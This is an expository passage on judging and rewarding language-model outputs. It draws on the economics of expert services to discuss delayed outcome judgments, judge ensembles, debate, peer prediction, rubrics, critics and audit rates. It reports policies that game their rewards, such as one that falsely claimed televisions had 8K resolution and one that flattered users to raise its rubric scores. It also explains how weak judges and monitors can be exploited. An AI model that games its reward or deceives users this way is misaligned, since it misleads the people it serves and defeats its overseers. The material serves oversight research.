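Advice rarely has an answer key, but a judge could wait to see its consequences before scoring it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The assistant can look up the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. A language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one version it judged them right after the customer's decision, and in the other only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues used these judgments to train small policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

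A decision scored −1 if the purchase did not meet the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the purchase was suitable, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. Training the policy on immediate judgments raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the value of their decisions to below zero. In one example, that policy claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, although none did. The policy trained on delayed judgments told the customer that none of them had it.

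Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants and rate it before and after learning the outcome.

| | Assistant trained on immediate judgments | Assistant trained on delayed judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

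People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, although the first assistant left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The delayed rating was also incomplete, because people who bought nothing could not find out whether the assistant had talked them out of a suitable purchase.

Real outcomes take time to observe, and exposing people to bad advice just to collect data is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the outcomes during training. Its forecasts can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that the policy has no incentive to distort them, because the simulator can make them without seeing the conversation. This protects against persuasive wording, but a policy could still learn to recommend options whose outcomes the simulator overestimates.

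The simulator also had an easy task, because a table listed the features of every product. Predicting whether a database repair will work requires knowledge that a weaker model may lack, so simulation will not help much there. Running the repair on a copy of the database would be better.

### How long to wait

Like a guarantee on the leaking cooler that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, a delayed score misses late faults if the waiting period is too short and counts unrelated ones if it is too long. The nightly job shows the tradeoff. Suppose that a bad repair makes the job fail on 10% of nights, and that unrelated faults stop it on 1% of nights. The checker fails the repair if the job stops at any time during the waiting period. As before, q and f are the shares of bad and good repairs that it fails. After n nights,

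q − f = 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Nights | Bad repairs caught (q) | Good repairs failed (f) | q − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 7 | 55% | 7% | 0.49 |
| 23 | 93% | 21% | 0.72 |
| 90 | nearly 100% | 60% | 0.40 |

The best waiting period is about 23 nights. After one week, the check falls just short of the 0.5 required in the worked example. After 90 nights, it falls short again because unrelated faults have stopped most of the good repairs. A developer who can tell the causes of failure apart can wait longer.

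Outcomes are easier to verify in software because a developer can often simulate 23 nights in an hour and test several repairs on identical copies of the system. With medical or career advice, a person follows one recommendation, and nobody learns how the alternative would have turned out. The person may also follow only part of the advice, which makes the outcome a poorer measure of its quality.

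### Which texts have an outcome to check

A text has a checkable outcome if someone can define success in advance and then observe whether the text achieved it, without relying on claims in the policy's output.

| Text | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Counterexample or solution to an equation | Substitution | Why it works |
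| Calculation | Comparison with a known answer | Faulty steps, errors in the key |
| Program | Tests | Untested cases, unnecessary code |
| Product recommendation | Whether the purchase meets the stated need | Better options the customer never saw |
| Repair or health advice | Observation over time | Late failures, other causes |
| Essay, story or words of comfort | Only readers' reactions | Almost everything, if the reader is a weak judge |

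Many answers combine several of these. In a reply about the nightly job, tests can check the corrected script, but they can't show whether it is longer than necessary, whether the user needed the warning about data loss, or whether the user could follow the explanation.

The checkable part may also be a small share of the work. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a calculation with a verifiable answer only late in a project, after constructing a theory and choosing a question worth asking. In their experience, agents that calculate almost perfectly still tend to propose problems that physicists find uninteresting. A developer can't score the choice of a problem against an answer key, and so still needs a judge to train a policy to choose better problems.

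## Second judges, separate rubrics and track records

A car owner who can't check a repair can ask a second mechanic, have one mechanic diagnose the fault and another fix it, or choose a garage with a good record. Economists have studied all three remedies. Developers have built counterparts to the first two, but track records are much harder to reproduce in training.

### Why agreement can show effort

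Suppose an illness has countless possible treatments, all at the same price, and only one of them works. Experts can find it only through a careful diagnosis, which takes effort that the patient can't see. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, studied such a market. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain, the patient should keep asking until two experts recommend the same treatment. Two careless experts would almost never agree by chance, so the patient can infer from a match that both were careful, without understanding either diagnosis.

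This remedy partly undermines itself, because if every expert were careful, the first recommendation would always be right and nobody would pay for a second. Experts would then have no reason to be careful, so some carelessness always remains in the economic model. A developer can avoid this problem by running a second judge on every answer, however good the answers have become.

Agreement is weaker evidence when experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each independently find the cause of a database fault 60% of the time. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 possible causes, an answer they agree on is right 99.6% of the time. If their wrong answers always name the same cause, an answer they agree on is right 69% of the time.

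Agreement also means less when there are few possible answers. Two judges that guess between "pass" and "fail" will agree half the time, so a shared "fail" is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong than if both judges had independently identified the same misspelled filename.

### Second opinions in the laboratory and in the field

In *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) tested whether second opinions reduce overtreatment. Sellers had to solve the customer's problem and charge for the treatment they provided, but they earned more from the more expensive treatment. Overtreatment fell significantly when customers could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions were cheaper, customers sought more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further. The cost of second opinions also offset some of the savings, so the market became more efficient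 only when they were cheap.

Field results have been less encouraging. Mentioning a second opinion did not help the dental patient in Zurich or the customers of German computer repair shops. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) found that successful repairs in those shops cost 228 euros on average with a second opinion and 189 without one. The average was highest, at 242 euros, when the first shop's supposed diagnosis was wrong.

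These field studies tested whether mentioning another opinion changes what an expert does. The laboratory customers could also compare two recommendations before buying, which is closer to what a developer does with two judges.

The quality of the second opinion matters too. Sah and Loewenstein's *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* reports, from four experiments, that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew if they knew the second opinion was low quality and shrank if they knew it was high quality. In training, a poor second judge can do harm even if the policy doesn't anticipate it, because the judge's errors go directly into the reward.

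### Ensembles and shared errors

The simplest second opinion in reward modeling is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) combined the scores of several small reward models cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting points when the models disagreed. These methods practically eliminated overoptimization when the ensemble chose the best of many answers. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it.

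Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models did not stop policies from exploiting errors that all the members shared, such as a preference for answers formatted as lists. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately, but even these members had errors in common.

A calculation shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose each judge catches 70% of failed answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones.

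| Rule for failing an answer | Failures caught (q) | Good answers failed (f) | q − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge objects, with no second opinion | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Either of two independent judges objects | 91% | 19% | 0.72 |
| Either of two judges with identical errors objects | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Any of five independent judges objects | nearly 100% | 41% | 0.59 |
| Most of five independent judges object | 84% | 1% | 0.83 |
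| Most of five judges with a shared blind spot object | 79% | 1% | 0.78 |

In the last row, all five judges miss the same fifth of failures, and their other errors are independent. On a test set, this ensemble looks almost as good as one with no shared errors, but training can make the failures that all five miss more common.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It found that judges favored models similar to themselves, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than a developer hopes. A less accurate judge can give a better second opinion if its mistakes differ from the first judge's.

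The laboratory finding about search costs also applies here. Five judges with 4 billion parameters each need about as much computing as one judge with 20 billion, and a generator can usually train longer against a larger judge before the quality of its outputs falls. A developer should therefore compare an ensemble with a single larger judge that uses the same amount of computing.

### Debate before a weaker judge

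In a debate, two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The judge may be able to follow an objection it would not have found by itself.

Customers sometimes benefit from mentioning a second opinion. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an audit of life insurance agents in India by Anagol and colleagues. Mentioning another agent's advice made no difference overall, but customers who reported a poor recommendation received better advice. Some agents may have wanted to show that they were more competent than their rival, while others may just have offered something the customer had not already turned down.

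*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compares debate with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for an answer that may be wrong. When the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Debate also improved on having the judge answer alone for reading questions where only the debaters could see the text, but the results on mathematics, logic and code were mixed. So debate helped most clearly when it gave the judge missing information, which a developer can often do more easily by supplying the source.

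Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates that an overseer facing a model 400 Elo points ahead in general ability would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of three other oversight games.

A debater can defend a wrong answer with an argument so long that the opponent can't locate the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this by having one model break the problem into smaller claims, so that the other only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Their proof that honesty wins assumes that the argument does not depend on very small changes in those estimates. The protocol also doesn't help when both models make the same error, because neither is likely to dispute the claim.

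### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict how other models will answer the same question, so no one has to judge whether the answer is right.

Suppose two models are asked why a nightly job failed. A small model can score the first answer without working out the cause itself, by measuring how much that answer helps it predict the second. Before reading the first answer, it estimates a 30% chance that the second will give a misspelled file name as the cause. After reading it, it raises the estimate to 60%. If the second answer does give that cause, a logarithmic score awards the first model log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 points. A misleading first answer that lowered the estimate to 15% would have scored −0.69.

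*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested such a reward on a model that researchers had fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy without correct answers as labels. A predictor with 135 million parameters did better than an ordinary judge with 7 billion.

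That is a striking result for a weak judge, but the model had probably known many of the right answers before the deceptive training. Restoring those answers may be easier than teaching it something new. Peer prediction has the same weakness as matching recommendations. If several models share a mistake, each wrong answer helps predict the others and earns a reward.

### One expert to diagnose, another to treat

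An expert who only diagnoses has no reason to recommend an expensive treatment that somebody else will sell. In 1973, Darby and Karni suggested separating diagnosis from treatment in this way. The separation is practical for prescription drugs, where doctors prescribe and pharmacies sell, but less so for car repair, where diagnosis and repair overlap.

Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017), in *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, tested this separation with participants playing doctors and patients. In one version, the same doctor prescribed and provided the treatment. In another, one doctor diagnosed and prescribed for free, and a different doctor provided the treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%. Efficiency rose by 5%, which was not statistically significant.

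When Greiner and colleagues let both doctors set their own prices, the combined price often exceeded the benefit patients could expect, and those patients stayed away. A developer doesn't have this coordination problem, because the models that diagnose, answer and judge don't bargain over the reward. But undertreatment can replace overtreatment in training too.

### Rubrics written before the answer

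A policy normally determines both what a question requires and how to answer it. A rubric separates these tasks by having another model or a person list what a good answer needs before seeing any answers. A judge then checks each answer against the list.

For the nightly job, a rubric might give points for correcting the file name and mentioning the missing data from the failed nights, and subtract points for adding a retry mechanism nobody asked for. Omissions are hard to notice because the judge has to think of what is missing, but here the rubric already lists it. A persuasive answer can't change what the rubric requires, although it can still influence how the judge applies it.

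Rubrics spread the cost of expertise over many answers. If a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt on each of five passes through the training data, one rubric is used to score 80 answers. A developer can therefore pay for a specialist or a much stronger model to write the rubric and use a cheap judge to score the answers against it.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had strong language models write rubrics for medical and scientific questions, using reference answers as a guide. Each rubric item had a level of importance, and some items described mistakes to avoid. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, policies trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher than those trained on a judge's overall rating. Rubrics also helped smaller judges agree more closely with human preferences. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may give policies trained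 this way an advantage.

The reward covers only the points the rubric lists. Suppose a good answer should make five points, but the rubric lists only four. Each listed point adds 2 to the reward and the length penalty subtracts 1, so the policy gains by including it. The fifth adds nothing and the length penalty still subtracts 1, so training removes it. If the rubric also lists a point the reader does not need, training adds it. A rubric can therefore cause undertreatment and overtreatment in the same answer, even if the judge marks every item correctly.

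The judge can make mistakes too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their policy learned to raise its score by praising the user's question and its own answer. They had to add a separate rubric to stop this.

### A critic that chooses what to check

Some tasks have too many requirements to list. A program, for example, may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads the policy's answer and names one requirement the answer probably fails, and an outside validator checks only that requirement. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets 1 point and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

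The reasoning is that an answer meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If R(c) is 1 when the answer meets requirement c and 0 otherwise, the answer is fully correct when the minimum of R(c) over all requirements is 1. A perfect critic would find that minimum with a single check.

Wu and colleagues tested this on biographies, using a validator that checked claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter policy.

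| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share of facts correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% | – |
| Ordinary reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% | – |
| Validator checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% | 438,949 |
| Validator checks the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% | 76,800 |

The critic's method produced the most accurate biographies and used less than a fifth as many checks as the exhaustive method. The ordinary reward model did much worse. With a smaller policy and four-sentence biographies, it raised the number of correct facts from 10.1 to 14.5 but also the number of incorrect ones from 6.4 to 8.7.

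In programming, the critic proposed test cases that the code might fail. The resulting policies scored higher on average than those of earlier methods, with only 9% of the training data.

The critic can be wrong about a fault without corrupting the reward, because the validator makes the final decision. The method is therefore attractive when the judge is weak but a reliable source or a program can settle individual points. The critic also has to name a possible fault in every answer, so checking continues even when faults become rare. In the game studied by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, the auditor had to pay for each check and could lose its incentive to audit.

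But the method still depends on the critic identifying the right fault. The critic and the policy started from the same model, so they may miss the same errors. The biography score also measures only whether the stated facts are correct, so leaving out an important event doesn't lower a policy's score.

### How often a stronger judge has to check

A developer who can't afford to have a strong judge score every answer can have it check a random sample. *Monitoring institutions in health care markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel, 2020) tested different audit rates in a laboratory market. The cheap treatment cost the doctor 2 points and sold for 3, while the expensive one cost 6 and sold for 8. A doctor who gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one therefore earned 6 points, compared with 1 or 2 for honest treatment. An auditor sometimes checked the decision and fined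 doctors who had cheated.

Auditing 35% or 65% of cases significantly reduced undertreatment and overcharging, and the market became more efficient. Auditing 10% did not reduce cheating.

The audit rate needed depends on the penalty. Angerer and colleagues cite an experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues in which participants reported the birth weights of newborns and earned more for reporting lower weights. Auditing 10% of reports cut false ones from almost three-quarters to about half. Anyone caught lost all their earnings except a show-up fee, whereas doctors in the other experiment lost only that round's profit. The audits also made false reports more common where an audit could not expose them.

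The worked example can show what rate a developer might need. There, the policy did the necessary work only if q − f exceeded 0.5. Suppose the regular judge manages only 0.4, while a stronger judge manages 0.8. If the stronger judge scores a random share a of the answers in place of the regular one, the condition becomes

0.4(1 − a) + 0.8a > 0.5,

so the developer has to audit more than 25% of answers. If the regular judge manages only 0.25, as it did on medical advice in the earlier example, the rate has to exceed 45%. Once the policy has found a phrase that always gets past the regular judge, the rate has to exceed 62.5%.

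Heavier penalties reduce the required audit rates. With an extra 24-point penalty for failing an audit, the rate in the first case falls from 25% to about 4%. But rare, large penalties make training erratic. If the policy writes eight answers to each prompt and the developer audits 4% of all answers, 72% of the groups of eight contain no audited answer. In the other groups, one failed audit can outweigh all the other scores, even though the stronger judge is sometimes wrong.

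A developer also needs audits to measure what share of failed answers the regular judge catches. Estimating a catch rate of around 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 failed answers. If one answer in ten fails, that means auditing about 3,700 randomly chosen answers. Estimating the rate separately for medicine, law and code would triple that number.

Audits requested by the customer can work as well as random ones. In another version of the experiment by Angerer and colleagues, patients could request an audit after seeing the result of their treatment. The threat of an audit reduced undertreatment and overcharging even when audits were expensive. The closest equivalent in training is to send an answer to the stronger judge when several weaker judges disagree about it. But the patients knew when a treatment had failed, whereas judges that share a blind spot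 will agree that a bad answer is good. A developer who audits disagreements therefore still needs some random audits.

### Keeping the audit unpredictable

People can respond to an audit before it happens. Cheo, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, sent healthy students posing as patients with mild colds to private clinics in Jinan, China, after telling half of the clinics to expect an undercover patient. All 47 unwarned clinics prescribed a drug, compared with 42 of the 47 warned clinics. The warning did not reduce prescriptions for antibiotics, the most worrying kind of unnecessary treatment in this setting. A reward model's score changes a policy only through training updates, so a planned audit does not affect the policy's behavior until the audit takes place.

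Developers can also audit the annotators whose preferences train the reward model by mixing in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have very certain answers and look like the rest of the work. Annotators who can recognize the questions can be careful on those alone.

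Adding hidden questions to check annotators' work helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. In the model by Liu and colleagues, annotators earn a bonus if they do well enough on these questions. Careful annotators would almost never fail a lenient test, but annotators could also pass it with less effort. The pass mark therefore has to be close to the level of effort the developer wants, so careful annotators sometimes miss it by chance. The variance in who gets the bonus falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of hidden questions. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces it only about 14-fold.

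Repeated tests also lose their value as people learn what they contain. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a company that trains its language models to do well on an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no reason to improve on anything else. The company does best by preparing for every task that might come up when the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private collection.

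But each round reveals some of the tasks. Under the model's assumptions, the loss from narrow preparation is at most m/(m + N) of its upper limit, where N is the number of possible tasks and m is the number drawn so far. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 drawn each round, this fraction is 17% after 10 rounds and 50% after 50. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of tasks. A policy that trains against the same audit judge for thousands of updates can similarly exploit the judge's weaknesses, even though it never sees a list of tasks.

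### Why a policy has no reputation to protect

*Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) presents a theoretical model in which customers who seek second opinions are more likely to keep experts honest when searching is cheap, and reputation is more likely to do so when searching is expensive. A developer whose audit judge is expensive to run would therefore want each audit to influence more than one answer.

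Reputation discourages cheating because a seller who is caught can lose future business. Suppose a mechanic earns 2 points on every honest visit and can gain an extra 4 by skimping on a repair. If the customer is sure to notice and leave, honesty is the better choice as long as the mechanic would otherwise expect more than two further visits.

Even in markets, reputation works less well than one might expect. Reputation alone did not reduce undertreatment in the 2011 experiment, and the prospect of repeat business did not improve car repairs. In theory, reputation can even do harm. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a mechanic whose last two customers both needed new engines. If the next one does too, the mechanic may recommend a smaller repair to avoid looking like someone who always replaces the engine. Laboratory tests have found hardly any sign of this effect, but they have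 also found smaller benefits from reputation than theory predicts.

Repeat visits can create another problem. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a dishonest mechanic who may begin with a cheap repair that won't work. The customer accepts it because it costs little, then comes back for the expensive repair because finding another mechanic would take more effort. A policy could similarly learn to give an incomplete first answer, which would lead to more questions, if its reward grew with the number of turns in a conversation.

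A policy trained on single answers has no equivalent of future customers to lose, because each answer is scored without regard to earlier ones, even those that failed an audit. The training update after a failed audit may make similar bad answers less likely, but it is a correction after the fact and doesn't give the policy an incentive to be honest where nobody is checking.

Adding a bonus for a good record doesn't solve this. If a developer gives every answer 2 extra points while the policy's recent audits are good, the bonus cancels out in group relative policy optimization because every answer to a prompt receives it. The developer could instead reward each answer with the average audit result of its batch of 100 answers. But each answer would then determine only a hundredth of its own reward, which would make it difficult to identify during training which answers had raised the average.

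Audit records can still guide the developer's own decisions. If several versions of a policy earn similar scores from the regular judge, the developer can choose the one that does best in audits. The developer can also track each judge's record. If audits show that a judge is reliable on code but not on medical advice, the developer can keep using it for code and pay for a better judge of medical advice.
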